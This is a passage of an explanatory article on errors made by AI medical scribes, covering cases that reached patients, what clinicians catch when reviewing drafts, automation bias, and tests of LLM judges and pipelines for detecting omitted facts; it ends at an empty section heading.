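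Multiplying the severity, occurrence and detectability scores can also put the wrong error first. Suppose a team uses five-point scales and gives an invented drug allergy a severity of 5, an occurrence of 1 and a detectability of 2, because the doctor who asked the question would probably notice. The product is 10. A missing negative finding with a severity of 2, an occurrence of 5 and a detectability of 4 has a product of 40, so it looks four times as risky, although only the invented allergy could kill someone. The scores are also only ranks, so a severity of 4 doesn't mean twice the harm of a 2. A sensible team would review every error with a severity of 5, whatever its product, and use the product to sort the middle of the list.

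Detectability is the hardest of the three scores to assign for clinical notes. It depends on how often clinicians miss each kind of error at sign-off, which a reviewer who has been told to look for errors can't learn from reading the draft.

### Errors that reached patients

The patient whose record mentioned psychedelic mushrooms was Rebecca Green, an Australian who had seen a urologist about kidney stones. Gefen, citing an investigation by Australia's ABC, reports that after surgery in March, Green found the error in a letter from the urologist to her family doctor. The letter said she was taking small doses of the mushrooms and suggested this could explain earlier bleeding around her kidney.

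A doctor who believed the suggested explanation would have had less reason to look for another cause of the bleeding. Green was also receiving compensation for a workplace injury and feared that a record of illegal drug use could affect her case. The urologist apologised and corrected the letter after she complained, but could not find out how the statement had got there. The harm Green describes is distress and worry about her compensation claim, and Gefen doesn't report that she lost any money or treatment.

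Patients in England have found similar errors. Healthwatch England's *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (July 2026) includes the account of a patient whose AI-drafted summary gave a wrong diagnosis. She worked in health care, recognised the mistake and got it corrected, but called it "a very traumatising experience". According to details from Stanciuc that the Guardian reported in August, the scribe had dropped the word "null" from the test result "null demyelination", which meant no sign of a kind of nerve damage that occurs in multiple sclerosis.

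Stanciuc describes three more potentially harmful errors from the same collection. One scribe replaced a prescribed drug with another that had a similar name, so the patient could get the wrong treatment. Another left out a consultant's instruction to ask for a repeat prescription of migraine medicine, so the patient could run out. A third recorded that a doctor had told a patient to continue taking Prozac, an antidepressant the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed. A later prescriber might avoid a useful drug because it interacts with Prozac.

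These cases can't show how often AI scribes cause harm. Healthwatch England received 44 stories through a survey that anyone could choose to answer, and it says it is unclear whether scribes produce more or fewer inaccuracies than clinicians. One story praised a clinic letter for being more accurate than earlier ones. Medical records also contained errors long before AI scribes were used. Pharmacy Business' *1 in 4 adults have spotted errors in their NHS medical records* covers an earlier Healthwatch survey, not about AI, in which people reported missing diagnoses and medicines as well as wrong personal details. Healthwatch warned then that inaccurate records could lead to serious harm or death.

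Nolan (2025), in *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses*, describes a case in which a false record led the health service to invite a healthy London man in his twenties to diabetic eye screening. He had been to hospital with severe tonsillitis. His GP practice used Annie, a tool from the company Anima Health that summarises incoming documents for a member of staff to review. The summary in his record didn't mention tonsillitis, and instead recorded chest pain, probable angina, type 2 diabetes and a list of medicines with doses. It gave the hospital's address as "Health Hospital", 456 Care Road, Health City.

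Matthew Noble, an NHS representative, said the staff member had spotted the mistake and was correcting it, but got distracted and saved the original version. The false diabetes entry presumably led to the invitation. The man worried for an evening, and the next day a nurse who was about to take his blood questioned the diagnosis. If he had arrived at an emergency department unconscious, the staff would have had a record of heart disease, diabetes and several drugs he had never taken. The address looks like placeholder text, so the tool may have summarised a sample document or made one up. A reader could have recognised the address as false at a glance, but would have had no such clue that "null" had been dropped.

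AusDoc's *Doctors using AI scribes say hallucinations are ‘frequent’* describes cases that doctors shared at a webinar held by Avant, an Australian organisation that defends doctors against claims. One scribe made up an entire neurological examination, and another recorded a prescription for an oral contraceptive as being for a male patient. Most readers would catch the contraceptive error because it is absurd. The invented examination is more dangerous, because if the patient later develops weakness in one arm, the next doctor will compare it with made-up findings.

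In the UK survey *Ambient AI in primary care*, 45 of the 141 GPs who used a scribe (32%) said they saw errors often or always, and 20 (14%) described errors with significant to critical implications. The GPs reported errors most often in consultations that involved several people, covered complex histories or were not held in English. The survey covered the scribes' output, so it can't show how many of those errors stayed in the record.

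None of these reports describes a physical injury, but that is weak evidence that none has occurred, because such an injury would be hard to recognise. If a doctor chooses a less effective drug because of a false allergy in the notes and the patient does badly, the decision will look reasonable from the chart. Tracing the decision back to a scribe would require the recording, which the clinic may have deleted. The patient may not know that the clinic used a scribe. In Healthwatch England's poll of 4,039 adults, 2,795 had had an appointment in the past year, and nearly 90% of those were not aware of AI scribing at any of their appointments, though in many cases probably none was used.

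The known cases also come largely from patients who read their records and could argue with a doctor. One person with a communication disability told Healthwatch England that the AI-generated notes on the NHS app did not match what they remembered or had meant to say, and that their GPs were unaware of their needs or unwilling to take account of them. A patient like this is more exposed to errors and less likely to get them corrected. A patient who doesn't read English, or never opens the app, would not find the error.

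Lawsuits may eventually produce better evidence. Brady (2026), in *Why AI scribes are a malpractice risk, according to experts*, reports warnings that scribes make hard-to-detect mistakes that could lead to medical errors and legal claims. In a malpractice case, lawyers can demand the draft, the signed note and the record of edits between them. If the clinic has kept all three, these records could show whether the scribe introduced the error and whether the clinician had a chance to remove it.

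## What clinicians catch and miss when they review a draft

Biro argues that clinicians reviewing a draft are more likely to let an omission through than a commission error, such as an invented examination or a wrong dose. A commission error is on the page, where the clinician can recognise it as false. To notice a missing symptom, the clinician has to remember it without a prompt, which is harder if they have seen several more patients before reading the draft.

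Biro's team inferred this from how memory works. They counted errors in drafts and did not test which ones a clinician would overlook at sign-off. O'Kane and colleagues repeat the argument and cite Anderson, Asgari and Kernberg in support, but those teams also counted errors in drafts.

Clinicians also need to remember the visit to recognise a false statement. *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 30 clinicians at the University of California, Irvine, who used the scribe Abridge. Some had caught drafts that gave a patient their spouse's transplant history or included a nurse's question about another patient's chemotherapy orders. Anyone who had been in the room would probably spot those errors. A false "Risks and benefits discussed" is much harder to spot, because the clinician usually does discuss them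 and would have to remember not doing so at this visit.

A delay before review should matter more for visit notes than for discharge summaries, because the clinician writing a discharge summary may not have been there for the earlier part of the stay. In the UC Davis survey, a quarter of the reviews took place more than 21 hours after the visit. Taylor doesn't report whether the physicians who waited longest noticed fewer omissions, which would be a simple test of Biro's argument.

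### What reviewers catch when somebody counts

In *CARE*, Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026) at Stanford tested software that flags errors in AI summaries of medical text. Three clinicians carried out 75 reviews with the source document available. Without the flags, they found 50.4% of the omissions.

These clinicians could look up what was missing instead of relying on memory, and they still overlooked half of it. So fading memory can't be the only reason people miss omissions, and readers still have to decide which missing details matter.

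That decision is also the main weakness of the 50.4% figure, which Bedi and colleagues call preliminary. The language model GPT-5 decided what counted as an omission, using a human-written summary as its guide. The team compared its labels with those of two clinicians using the F1 score, which is 1 when two sets of labels match exactly. GPT-5 scored 0.80 against the clinicians on summaries of hospital stays and 0.66 on visit notes. The clinicians scored only 0.85 and 0.72 against each other, so some of the omissions that reviewers "missed" may be things they would have left out on purpose. GPT-5 also applied the label very broadly in the collection of hospital stays, marking almost half of all source sentences as omissions.

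The 50.4% also covers only omissions, so by itself it can't show that omissions are harder to catch than other errors. That comparison requires the same reviewers to look for both. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* cites a planted-error study of AI-drafted messages to patients in which physicians caught omissions about as often as objective errors, roughly a quarter to a third of each.

Nobody seems to have planted errors in an ambient scribe's drafts and counted how many the clinician found. Raka and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that no study had measured whether trainees catch the errors in AI notes, or whether the notes they sign are accurate. They propose an exercise that could measure both. A trainee would see a simulated patient with a scribe running, then correct a draft in which the teachers had planted omissions, inaccuracies and inventions. The teachers would record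 how many of each type the trainee found, and the trainee would say how confident they were of having found everything. The simulated visit is essential because Biro's argument is about the clinician's memory of the visit, which a reviewer who wasn't in the room doesn't have.

The best result for human review comes from dictation. O'Kane and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Zhou and colleagues in which review cut the share of speech-recognition notes with a clinically significant error from 63.6% to 7.8%. But the reviewers were professional transcriptionists, and they had a simpler standard than a clinician reading an AI draft. Everything the doctor dictates is supposed to appear in the note, so they could count any missing phrase as an error without judging whether it mattered.

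### Residents with three minutes to edit

Small and colleagues came closer to ordinary practice by asking residents, who are doctors in specialist training, to edit drafts under time pressure. They used 100 randomly selected admissions to NYU Langone Health in December 2023, each lasting four to eight days. For each admission they had two versions of the hospital course (the narrative part of the discharge summary), one written by a physician and the other by a language model built into the record system.

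Ten residents edited the texts without knowing which version was which. They had ten minutes to read a patient's record and three minutes to edit, with instructions to make each text complete, concise, cohesive and free of confabulations (invented content). Eight hospitalists, who had also spent ten minutes reading the record, then compared the two edited versions.

The residents changed 31.5% of the AI text and 44.8% of the physicians' text, but the team estimated that these edits altered the meaning by only 2.4% and 4.9%. Most of the editing therefore seems to have been rewording and cutting. The residents may still have corrected important errors, since fixing one wrong dose hardly changes the overall meaning of a long narrative.

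The table shows how the hospitalists compared the edited versions. Positive numbers favour the AI version.

| Quality after editing | AI compared with physician | Could chance explain it? |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | +3.00 | Very unlikely (P < .001) |
| Concise | −1.02 | Yes (P = .20) |
| Cohesive | +0.70 | Yes (P = .60) |
| Free of confabulations | −0.98 | Unlikely (P = .002) |
| All four combined | +1.70 | Yes (P = .46) |

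After the residents' edits, the AI versions had fewer gaps than the physicians' versions but more inventions. The inventions were probably hard to recognise on the page, because the residents hadn't treated these patients and an invented event would have looked as plausible to them as a real one. *Advancing Toward Clinical Deployment of AI-Generated Discharge Summaries* (Subramanian and Rosner, 2025), a commentary on the study, makes the same point about subtle errors. (Subramanian has received fees from two scribe vendors, Suki and Ambience Healthcare.) A doctor who had looked after the patient all week might catch more of the inventions.

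The hospitalists' scores are comparisons, so they can't show what share of the inventions or gaps the residents fixed. The AI drafts may have started with more inventions and fewer gaps. Subramanian and Rosner suggest another possibility, that AI drafts lead people to make more documentation errors.

Small's team also worked with the vendor on a version that links each statement to the note it came from. These links should make invented statements, which will have no source or the wrong one, much quicker to check. They help less with omissions, because missing content has no link.

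### Students who wrote their own note first

Talwalkar (2026), in *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe on Medical Student Objective Structured Clinical Examination Notes*, tested what happens when reviewers have already written a complete note of their own. In a May 2025 exam, all 104 first-year medical students at Yale saw an actor playing a patient and wrote up the visit. Abridge, an AI scribe, then produced a note from the recording. Forty-seven students volunteered to read the AI note and submit a second version of their own note, with any changes they wanted. Trained fourth-year students scored both versions on ten elements without knowing that the notes came in pairs.

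Very little changed. The clearest difference was in the chief complaint, the line that states why the patient came. The number of fully acceptable entries fell from 21 to 16, and the number of unacceptable ones rose from 3 to 7. Full marks required the duration of the symptom, which only 8 of the 47 AI notes gave in that line. Some students therefore seem to have replaced their own wording with a shorter version that left out the duration. That detail was probably in the note they had just written, so they didn't need to recall it.

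The evidence that automation bias caused the decline is weak, though Talwalkar calls the decline a reminder of it. The P value was .05, and the team tested ten elements without adjusting for multiple comparisons. If the AI notes had no effect, ten independent tests would still produce at least one result that strong about 40% of the time. The students may also have preferred the shorter line, since 79% agreed that the AI note was more concise than theirs.

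Just over half of the participants (26 of 47) did notice that the AI note left out important details, yet 31 thought it would be helpful as a first draft. Writing their own notes first probably protected them, because it made them reach their own judgement before they saw the AI's. Psychologists call this a cognitive forcing strategy. A clinician with an AI scribe normally starts from the draft and has no note of their own to compare it with, so the Yale result is likely to be a best case.

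### Why edits don't show that errors were caught

Researchers can compare thousands of drafts with the signed notes without asking clinicians to do anything extra. The vendor of the UC Davis scribe counted the words that physicians added, deleted or replaced and divided the total by the length of the final note. Because of technical problems, it could supply this figure for only 960 of the pilot's 7,545 notes. The median for those notes was 9.0%, and physicians signed 143 of them (14.9%) unchanged. The average for individual physicians ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%.

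In the commentary *Is AI turning you from physician to proofreader?*, Bala (2026), who works for a medical billing company, takes these numbers as a sign that physicians are skimming. But a physician who reads a draft carefully and finds nothing wrong also leaves it unedited, and in the same pilot physicians had no concerns about 68% of the drafts they judged. If the unedited notes had faults as often as the judged ones, about 46 of the 143 unedited notes went into the record with at least one fault. The true number could be lower, because physicians have more reason to edit a faulty draft, or higher, if some of them signed without reading.

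The share of words a physician changes also has little to do with how serious an error was. Restoring the missing "null" in "null demyelination" changes one word, or 0.3% of a 300-word note, while rewriting an accurate 60-word paragraph to suit the physician's taste changes at least 20%.

In Taylor's data, ear, nose and throat doctors changed a median of 34.4% of the words in their notes, about four times as much as family doctors did, yet they reported no concerns about any of the 26 drafts they judged for the survey. The numbers are small and the notes they edited may not be the ones they judged, but the heavy editing doesn't seem to have been a response to errors they thought worth reporting.

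Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, compared the AI-drafted sections of notes with the final text for 200 patient visits with 73 clinicians at UC Irvine. They found 1,804 edits, about nine per note. Of these, 855 replaced words, 556 inserted them and 393 deleted them.

When the researchers grouped the edits by sentence, 40.0% of the groups involved tests, procedures or orders, 30.3% symptoms, 27.3% medicines and 25.9% diagnoses, and a group could belong to several categories. Some edits look like corrections, such as one that changed an epilepsy drug's twice-daily dose from "one pump" to 500 mg. Others are ambiguous. One clinician changed a diagnosis of dermatomyositis, an inflammatory disease of muscle and skin, to a suspected drug reaction after a blood test came back negative. The draft may have accurately recorded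 what the clinician thought during the visit.

The team had neither the recordings nor a check on the final notes, so they couldn't tell which edits fixed errors and which introduced them. They included only notes that clinicians had edited, so the study can't tell us anything about notes signed without changes. The 556 insertions also can't all be counted as omissions that a clinician recalled, because some may be content the recording never contained, such as unspoken findings or history from the chart.

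In the interviews with 30 Irvine clinicians, the researchers asked why people edit. The counts below are the number who gave each reason.

| Reason for editing | Clinicians (of 30) |
|---|---|
| Make the note professional and quick to read | 26 |
| Add detail and precision that the specialty needs | 25 |
| Meet billing, legal and evidence standards | 25 |
| Correct facts, transcription or who said what | 17 |

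Correcting errors was the reason participants gave least often for editing drafts. The researchers showed them examples of edits, which will have influenced their answers, and a clinician who adds detail may well be repairing an omission. One said they usually add relevant negatives that the AI didn't catch when editing the history. Others add detail because it supports a higher charge or protects them if a diagnosis turns out to be wrong. An insurer, for example, may want a record of several weeks of physical therapy before it pays for spinal surgery.

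Clinicians also change how certain a note sounds. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) compared clinicians' replacement passages with the AI's original wording and found that clinicians added words such as "likely" more often than they removed them. Changing "due to" to "likely due to" corrects an error if the clinician was unsure during the visit, but it may also be a habit meant to reduce legal risk. For example, a doctor writing a rheumatology note might put "low suspicion for lupus" because they have learned never to write "not lupus".

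A clinic could still learn something from editing data by tracking how each clinician's editing changes over time. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026) reports that editing varied more between individual clinicians than between specialties, with one small group changing very little and another changing a great deal. Taylor and colleagues suggest tracking the share of notes that physicians sign unedited. A physician who used to edit nine notes in ten and now edits half of them may have a better scribe or may have stopped reading the drafts, and someone would have to check the notes to find out which.

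### How many omissions reviewers would have to catch

Even without a good measurement of what clinicians catch, it's possible to work out how well they would have to do. The doctors who checked notes for Asgari's team found 84 major hallucinations, meaning commission errors of any kind, and 286 major omissions. If reviewers catch a share *h* of the hallucinations and a share *o* of the omissions, equal numbers remain when:

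84 × (1 − *h*) = 286 × (1 − *o*)

If clinicians catch half of the major hallucinations, 42 remain, so they can miss only 42 of the 286 major omissions and must catch about 85% of them. If they catch half of both kinds, 42 major hallucinations and 143 major omissions remain in the 450 notes.

The 286 are transcript sentences, not separate facts, so the last column of the table shows how the result would change if each omitted fact took up two sentences.

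| Hallucinations caught | Omissions to catch, counted as sentences | Omissions to catch, at two sentences per fact |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | 41% |
| 25% | 78% | 56% |
| 50% | 85% | 71% |
| 75% | 93% | 85% |
| 90% | 97% | 94% |

The more hallucinations reviewers catch, the more omissions they must catch to keep the remaining omissions from outnumbering the remaining hallucinations. Counting by sentence, even reviewers who caught no hallucinations would need to find 71% of the omissions (top row). The clinicians in the Stanford test found 50.4%. At that rate, 142 major omissions would remain, more than the number of hallucinations before review. If each omitted fact takes up two sentences, about 71 omitted facts would remain, and they would still outnumber the remaining hallucinations unless reviewers caught fewer than about 16% of the hallucinations.

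Clinicians may catch more than 50.4% of serious omissions, because Bedi and colleagues counted omissions of every severity and a clinician is more likely to overlook a missing vitamin than a missing diagnosis. In a busy clinic, the share of all omissions caught may be lower than 50.4%, because most clinicians there don't have the transcript open.

The result also depends heavily on the scribe, since notes drafted with the best prompt from Asgari's team had no major omissions for reviewers to catch. The UC Davis figures can't be used in the formula because they include only errors that the reviewers noticed.

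### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Bala argues that better scribes make it worse, because clinicians are more likely to skim drafts that are nearly always right than drafts that are wrong half the time. In the UC Davis survey, about one draft in 19 had an error rated 4 or 5. At that rate, a physician who sees 20 patients a day would get roughly one such draft daily, among many that need only small changes or none.

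O'Kane and colleagues add that readers could scrutinize a fluent note with a serious error less than a rough one. The results from the NYU residents partly fit this idea. The residents left more inventions in the AI texts without knowing that a machine had written them, so trust in the technology is unlikely to be the explanation. They may have checked less carefully because the text read like a competent colleague's work, but the AI drafts also started with more inventions, which would produce the same result.

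Direct evidence of automation bias in signed notes is hard to find. Most of what researchers know about it comes from other tasks, such as reading mammograms with AI suggestions. Talwalkar cites research in which people with more experience and more confidence in their own decisions relied less on automated systems. This suggests that trainees are at greater risk, and they also save the most time with scribes. Raka and colleagues cite a study of 8,581 clinicians in which those who adopted a scribe spent 13 fewer minutes in the record system per eight scheduled hours, while resident physicians saved 94 minutes. Residents may have more typing to save, but some of the difference could also come from lighter checking, which time records can't show.

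Careful review uses up time the scribe was supposed to save. In simulations cited by O'Kane and colleagues, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. At that pace, 20 visits would require an hour and a half of editing. Clinicians will struggle to do this editing if their clinic fills the saved time with extra appointments, and Bala advises practices to protect time for it.

### How official bodies rely on sign-off

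Regulators and health services mostly deal with the risk by making the clinician responsible. NHS England expects users to approve every output and holds them or their practice liable.

The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care takes a similar position in its 2025 guidance on scribes, which Bala quotes. It holds clinicians responsible for the quality and accuracy of what the scribe puts in the record, but warns that they are "susceptible to automation bias" when they accept the output as accurate and complete.

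Biro wrote in 2025 that the burden of testing AI scribes in the United States fell on individual facilities because there was no standard way to evaluate them. After its pilot, the UC Davis team concluded that careful review by clinicians "remains imperative". The team is investigating whether the vendor's editing figures track physicians' own ratings closely enough to use for long-term monitoring.

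Making clinicians responsible for a note gives them a reason to check it, but it doesn't help them see what is missing. O'Kane and colleagues warn that clinicians could become "liability sinks" for AI, taking the blame for errors they had little chance of catching. Practical advice also focuses more on errors visible on the page. Bala tells clinicians to check medications and diagnoses first. Guo and colleagues recommend a fixed routine that starts with drug names and doses, details of tests, patient identifiers and how certain each diagnosis sounds. A clinician could follow either set of advice perfectly and not notice that the note leaves out the patient's weight loss.

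A checklist of what the note should contain would help with some omissions, because clinicians could check the draft against it instead of relying on memory. O'Kane and colleagues' checklist for dentists includes consent and safety-netting, the advice about when to come back. A GP's version might add allergies and a working diagnosis. With that list, a reader would have caught the missing gastroenteritis diagnosis without remembering anything about the visit. It would be less useful for catching the omission of an unexpected remark, such as a patient mentioning trouble at home on the way out.

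Some Irvine clinicians prevent omissions before there is a draft to review by saying more aloud for the AI scribe. They describe examination findings as they go, name the body part when a patient points to it, and sum up the plan for each problem at the end of the visit. Guo and colleagues warn that the added medical jargon could confuse patients who already struggle to follow. Speaking aloud also can't help with anything the clinician forgets to say.

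## What software can check before the clinician signs

An LLM judge is a second language model that compares a note with its source and reports problems. The simplest judges cost about half a cent per note, so a clinic could afford to check every draft.

Composo, the evaluation company whose staff audited the three commercial scribes, uses such a judge in its own products. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, by the same team, includes the full prompt. The model receives the transcript, the note and a definition of errors: invented content, materially wrong facts, and conclusions that go beyond what was said. For each difference in wording, it decides whether the difference would change a clinician's understanding of the patient. It gives one yes-or-no answer for the whole note. The prompt also includes the line "Omissions are NOT errors", so this judge would pass a note that left out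 the diagnosis.

### Five hundred pairs of notes

The team wanted to know whether a judge could find omissions if told to look for them. They built 500 pairs of notes, each with a clean note and a copy containing one known error. They removed a fact from the copy in 298 pairs and added or altered one in the other 202. After setting aside five pairs, they tested judges on 293 omissions, 202 commission errors and 112 clean notes.

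The main measure was a paired score, the share of pairs in which the judge gave the flawed note a lower score than its clean copy. Ties counted as half, so a judge that guessed would get 0.5 on average.

The team tested eight designs, covering every combination of three choices: whether the judge checked only that the transcript supported the note or also looked for important omissions, whether it answered yes or no or gave a score from 0 to 10, and whether it answered once or eight times with the answers combined. All eight used the same OpenAI model, without lengthy reasoning before it answered, because the team wanted to match the cost and time limits of checks that run inside products.

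The eight designs had paired scores of 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered content, but only 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions. The design that scored highest on omissions looked for missing content, gave a score and answered eight times. The simplest yes-or-no judge scored 0.500 on omissions, the level expected by chance.

A clinic has no clean copy to compare with, so the judge has to flag a single note or let it pass. At its preset threshold, the best design flagged 8.3% of notes with an omission and 6.5% of clean ones, a difference that chance could explain. Two of the yes-or-no designs flagged 40% to 42% of notes with an omission, but also 32% of clean ones.

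The team tested for commission errors using both errors it had planted and 300 texts that physicians outside the study had labelled. On those 300 texts, the best design caught 51.3% of the wrong statements while flagging 10% of the correct texts. There is no equivalent outside test for omissions.

The size of the gap depends on the model. With a Gemini model as the judge, a plain prompt that asked for a score and mentioned missing content flagged about 20% of the notes with an omission and at most 3.6% of the clean ones. None of the eight designs achieved this result with the OpenAI model. Gemini was still much better at finding commission errors than omissions.

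### Why a gap gives the model nothing to check

A judge can search the transcript for an invented aspirin allergy that appears in the note. If the note says nothing about allergies, there is no phrase to search for, so the judge has to check the transcript for allergies without that cue.

Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) found the same weakness outside medicine in *AbsenceBench*. They gave models a poem, a number sequence or a set of code changes, along with a copy with about a tenth of the lines or numbers deleted, and asked what was missing. They also tested three of the models on copies with inserted lines. On poems, the three scored almost 99.5% at finding insertions but between 30% and 74% at finding deletions, on a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms. These models date from early 2025, so the scores are out of date.

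Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause is attention, the mechanism a language model uses to pick out and use the relevant parts of a text. A deleted line leaves no text to attend to. When they put a marker at each deletion, scores rose by 35.7% on average. A judge can't use this fix on a clinical note, because it would have to know where the gap is to place the marker.

Rewording the judge's prompt did little. When the Composo team deleted the prompt's sentence about omissions, the share of notes with omissions that the judge flagged fell from 16.4% to 13.1%. Adding an instruction to report significant omissions raised the share to 25.6%, but all three versions also flagged 12.1% of the clean notes. The team also tried an automatic optimiser, which runs a prompt on examples and has a model rewrite it based on the mistakes. At the same settings, the optimiser's prompts did no better on consultations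 it hadn't used.

### List the facts, then look for each one

Detection improved when the team replaced the open question "Is anything missing?" with many closed ones, such as "Does the note record the clindamycin allergy?" They did this in two ways. One is a pipeline of separate steps:

1. A model reads the transcript, without seeing the note, and lists the clinically important facts, about 39 on average.
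2. Another model removes facts that are duplicated or unsupported, and grades the rest as critical, supporting or peripheral.
3. The judge marks each fact as fully present in the note, partly present or absent.
4. The software searches the note again for every fact marked absent.
5. It flags the note if any critical fact is still missing.

If the last step averages the verdicts into a single coverage score, one missing fact among 38 barely changes the result. Clean notes averaged 0.953 and notes with an omission averaged 0.929. On a subset of the pairs, a threshold on the average caught 7.6% of the omission notes, while the rule about critical facts caught 20.6% with the same verdicts and the same rate of false alarms.

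The other version is a single prompt from the optimiser's first search. It tells the model to list the facts in the transcript and then check the note for each. It did badly until the team let the model reason at length before answering, which gave it room to write the list. The model then gave more than 90% of the clean notes 10 out of 10, so the team flagged any note that scored below 10 in at least two of three runs.

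| Checker | Paired score, omissions | Paired score, commission errors | Omission notes flagged | Clean notes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the eight designs | 0.634 | 0.939 | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Single prompt | 0.670 | 0.978 | 36.9% | 6.2% |
| Pipeline | 0.795 | 0.661 | 24.6% | 2.7% |

The single prompt catches more and costs about 5 cents a note, against 45 cents for the pipeline. But its only flag is a number below 10, so the clinician has to reread the whole note against the transcript. The pipeline names the missing fact and quotes the passage where it came up, which a clinician can check in seconds.

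The pipeline is weak at detecting commission errors, such as an invented allergy, because they don't remove anything from the list of facts. A clinic that used it would also need an ordinary judge.

A physician on the team reviewed ten notes on which the pipeline and the best ordinary judge disagreed, without knowing which verdict came from which, and agreed with the pipeline every time. Of ten facts that the pipeline had flagged as critical, the same physician independently rated only one as critical, but rated all ten as clinically material. The team designed the pipeline and their company sells evaluation tools, so an independent test would carry more weight.

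### When the fact survives somewhere else

Both versions fail when a fact is missing from one part of the note but appears in another. For example, the examination section may omit a finding that the assessment cites. Of the benchmark's 57 notes of this kind, the pipeline flagged none and the single prompt flagged four, about as many as its false-alarm rate would produce.

Under the definitions used here, a fact that a reader can still recover in full is misplaced, not omitted, so an omission checker should not flag it. Excluding those 57 notes, the pipeline caught 30.5% of the remaining omissions and the single prompt caught 44.1%.

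In about 90% of the benchmark's cases, though, the surviving statement was under a different heading, where a hurried doctor may not look. The team suggests checking the facts section by section, so that the software would report a finding missing from the examination section even if the assessment mentions it, but they haven't tested this.

### A thousand notes

Suppose 154 of a practice's 1,000 drafts leave out something important, which is the rate of confirmed omissions in the audit by Fox and colleagues. The single prompt would flag about 57 of these 154 drafts and, by mistake, about 52 of the other 846, so about half of its 109 flags would be correct. The pipeline would flag about 38 drafts correctly and 23 wrongly, so about three in five of its flags would be correct.

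The single prompt would miss most of the omissions. Of the 891 notes it didn't flag, 97 would still have an omission. That is about 11%, only slightly below the 15% among all the drafts. If clinicians read unflagged notes less carefully as a result, the checker could do more harm than good.

These figures use the benchmark's rates, but the rates were different on notes from real products. The team ran the checkers, with the same thresholds, on 261 notes that the three commercial scribes had written for the audit. Of these, 87 had a confirmed omission and 174 had no confirmed error. The table applies the benchmark's rates and the rates from these notes to the 1,000 drafts.

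| Checker | Rates from | Flagged, of 154 with an omission | Flagged, of the other 846 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the eight designs | Benchmark | 13 | 55 |
| Best of the eight designs | Scribes' notes | 46 | 83 |
| Single prompt | Benchmark | 57 | 52 |
| Single prompt | Scribes' notes | 131 | 374 |
| Pipeline | Benchmark | 38 | 23 |
| Pipeline | Scribes' notes | 80 | 190 |

At the rates for the scribes' notes, the single prompt would flag half of the practice's notes. The thresholds failed because clean notes in the benchmark are nearly complete, whereas real drafts leave out small things throughout. The pipeline found an average of 2.0 missing facts per scribe's note, compared with 1.1 in the benchmark. Some of the 374 flags may also be right, since the audit's strict reviewers rejected most suspected omissions.

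The single prompt did better when the team reset its threshold to flag only scores below 8. It then caught 32.2% of the scribes' notes with an omission (about 50 of the 1,000 drafts) and wrongly flagged 5.2% of the others (about 44). The team chose that threshold using the same notes, so it would probably do somewhat worse on new ones. They did not reset the pipeline's threshold. When the pipeline flagged a note with a confirmed omission, it usually named the right fact (34 of 45 notes, according to a rough comparison of the wording).

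With the original threshold, the single prompt's false-alarm rate ranged from 30% to 71% across the three scribes. A clinic would therefore have to set the threshold using human-checked notes from its own scribe, and probably reset it whenever the vendor changed the software.

### Links back to the source

Some products leave the checking to the clinician but make it faster. Abridge's *Verify a Note With Linked Evidence* explains that clinicians can highlight any text in a draft to see the matching part of the transcript and play the original audio. AWS HealthScribe, Amazon's documentation service, links every sentence of a summary to the transcript.

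A clinician who checks an invented examination against the linked transcript will find no supporting passage, or one about something else. Playing the audio can also reveal a misheard dose. But a clinician could find support for every sentence in a note and still miss that it lacks a diagnosis. A clinician interviewed for Mayo Clinic's *Impact of artificial intelligence-based clinical documentation tools on clinical workflow* described the transcript and linked evidence as helpful for dealing with gaps, but a clinician has to notice a gap first.

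Software could also use the links to show the parts of the transcript that the note leaves out. Much of that would be greetings and small talk, so the software would have to pick out what matters. In the Stanford system by Bedi and colleagues, a model rates how important each source sentence is and whether the summary covers it, and the system highlights sentences that look both important and missing. The team sets the cut-offs on labelled examples so that, on average, the system misses no more than 15% of a document's omissions. The method needs at least 19 labelled documents from the place where it will run.

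In a small trial, clinicians working without the software's highlights found about half of the omissions. With the highlights, 79.0% of omissions were either found by the clinician or pointed out by the software, and reviews took no longer (11.3 minutes on average, against 11.4). Clinicians themselves found 60.3% of omissions with the highlights, an increase that could be due to chance. The trial also doesn't show that the highlights improved the final summaries. When software rechecked the edited summaries, omissions had fallen by similar amounts with and without the highlights.

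The amount of highlighted text is a bigger obstacle in hospitals than in clinics. The system highlighted about 15 of 52 source sentences for simulated visits, but about 236 of 359 for one set of discharge summaries, so a doctor who read all the highlights there would be reading most of the chart.

### Asking the clinician

None of these tools can recover a finding that nobody said aloud, but the software built by Cohen and colleagues at Amazon asks for it. It drafts a note, asks the question whose answer would add most to it, and updates the draft with the reply. It repeats this until it reaches a set number of rounds or has nothing useful to ask. Questions can have at most 20 words and answers at most five. To write the prompts, the team collected typical questions from a clinical scribe, such as "What was heard on lung auscultation?"

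On the 3,000 real visits, asking five questions raised the share of the health-record note's facts that appeared in the draft only from 46.9% to 48.8%, and most of that gain came from the first question. Cohen and colleagues had estimated that a short answer from the clinician could supply nearly half of the missing facts, which would have raised the share by about 25 percentage points.

The likely reason is that the software has only the transcript and the draft. If a doctor notices a swollen ankle but doesn't mention it, the software has no cue to ask about ankles. It could ask a general question about the examination, but five words leave little room for an answer. The method did better where the transcript contained a clue. When the team replaced explicit facts in simulated visits with phrases such as "same as last time", the questions raised the share of facts in the draft from 67.7%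 to 74.0%.

These results are also a best case, because a language model with access to the finished note, not a real clinician, answered the questions. A busy doctor might ignore the questions or answer them wrongly.

Asking too much can also damage a note. About 8% of the questions for notes made the draft worse. Across notes and billing codes, the most common problem was asking about something already settled. In many of the harmful cases, the answer added nothing, but the software rewrote the draft anyway and introduced errors. Cohen and colleagues recommend leaving the draft unchanged after such an answer. They also found that nearly all of the improvement in notes came from simple questions, which need only a yes or no or a single fact.

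### Letting software fill the gaps

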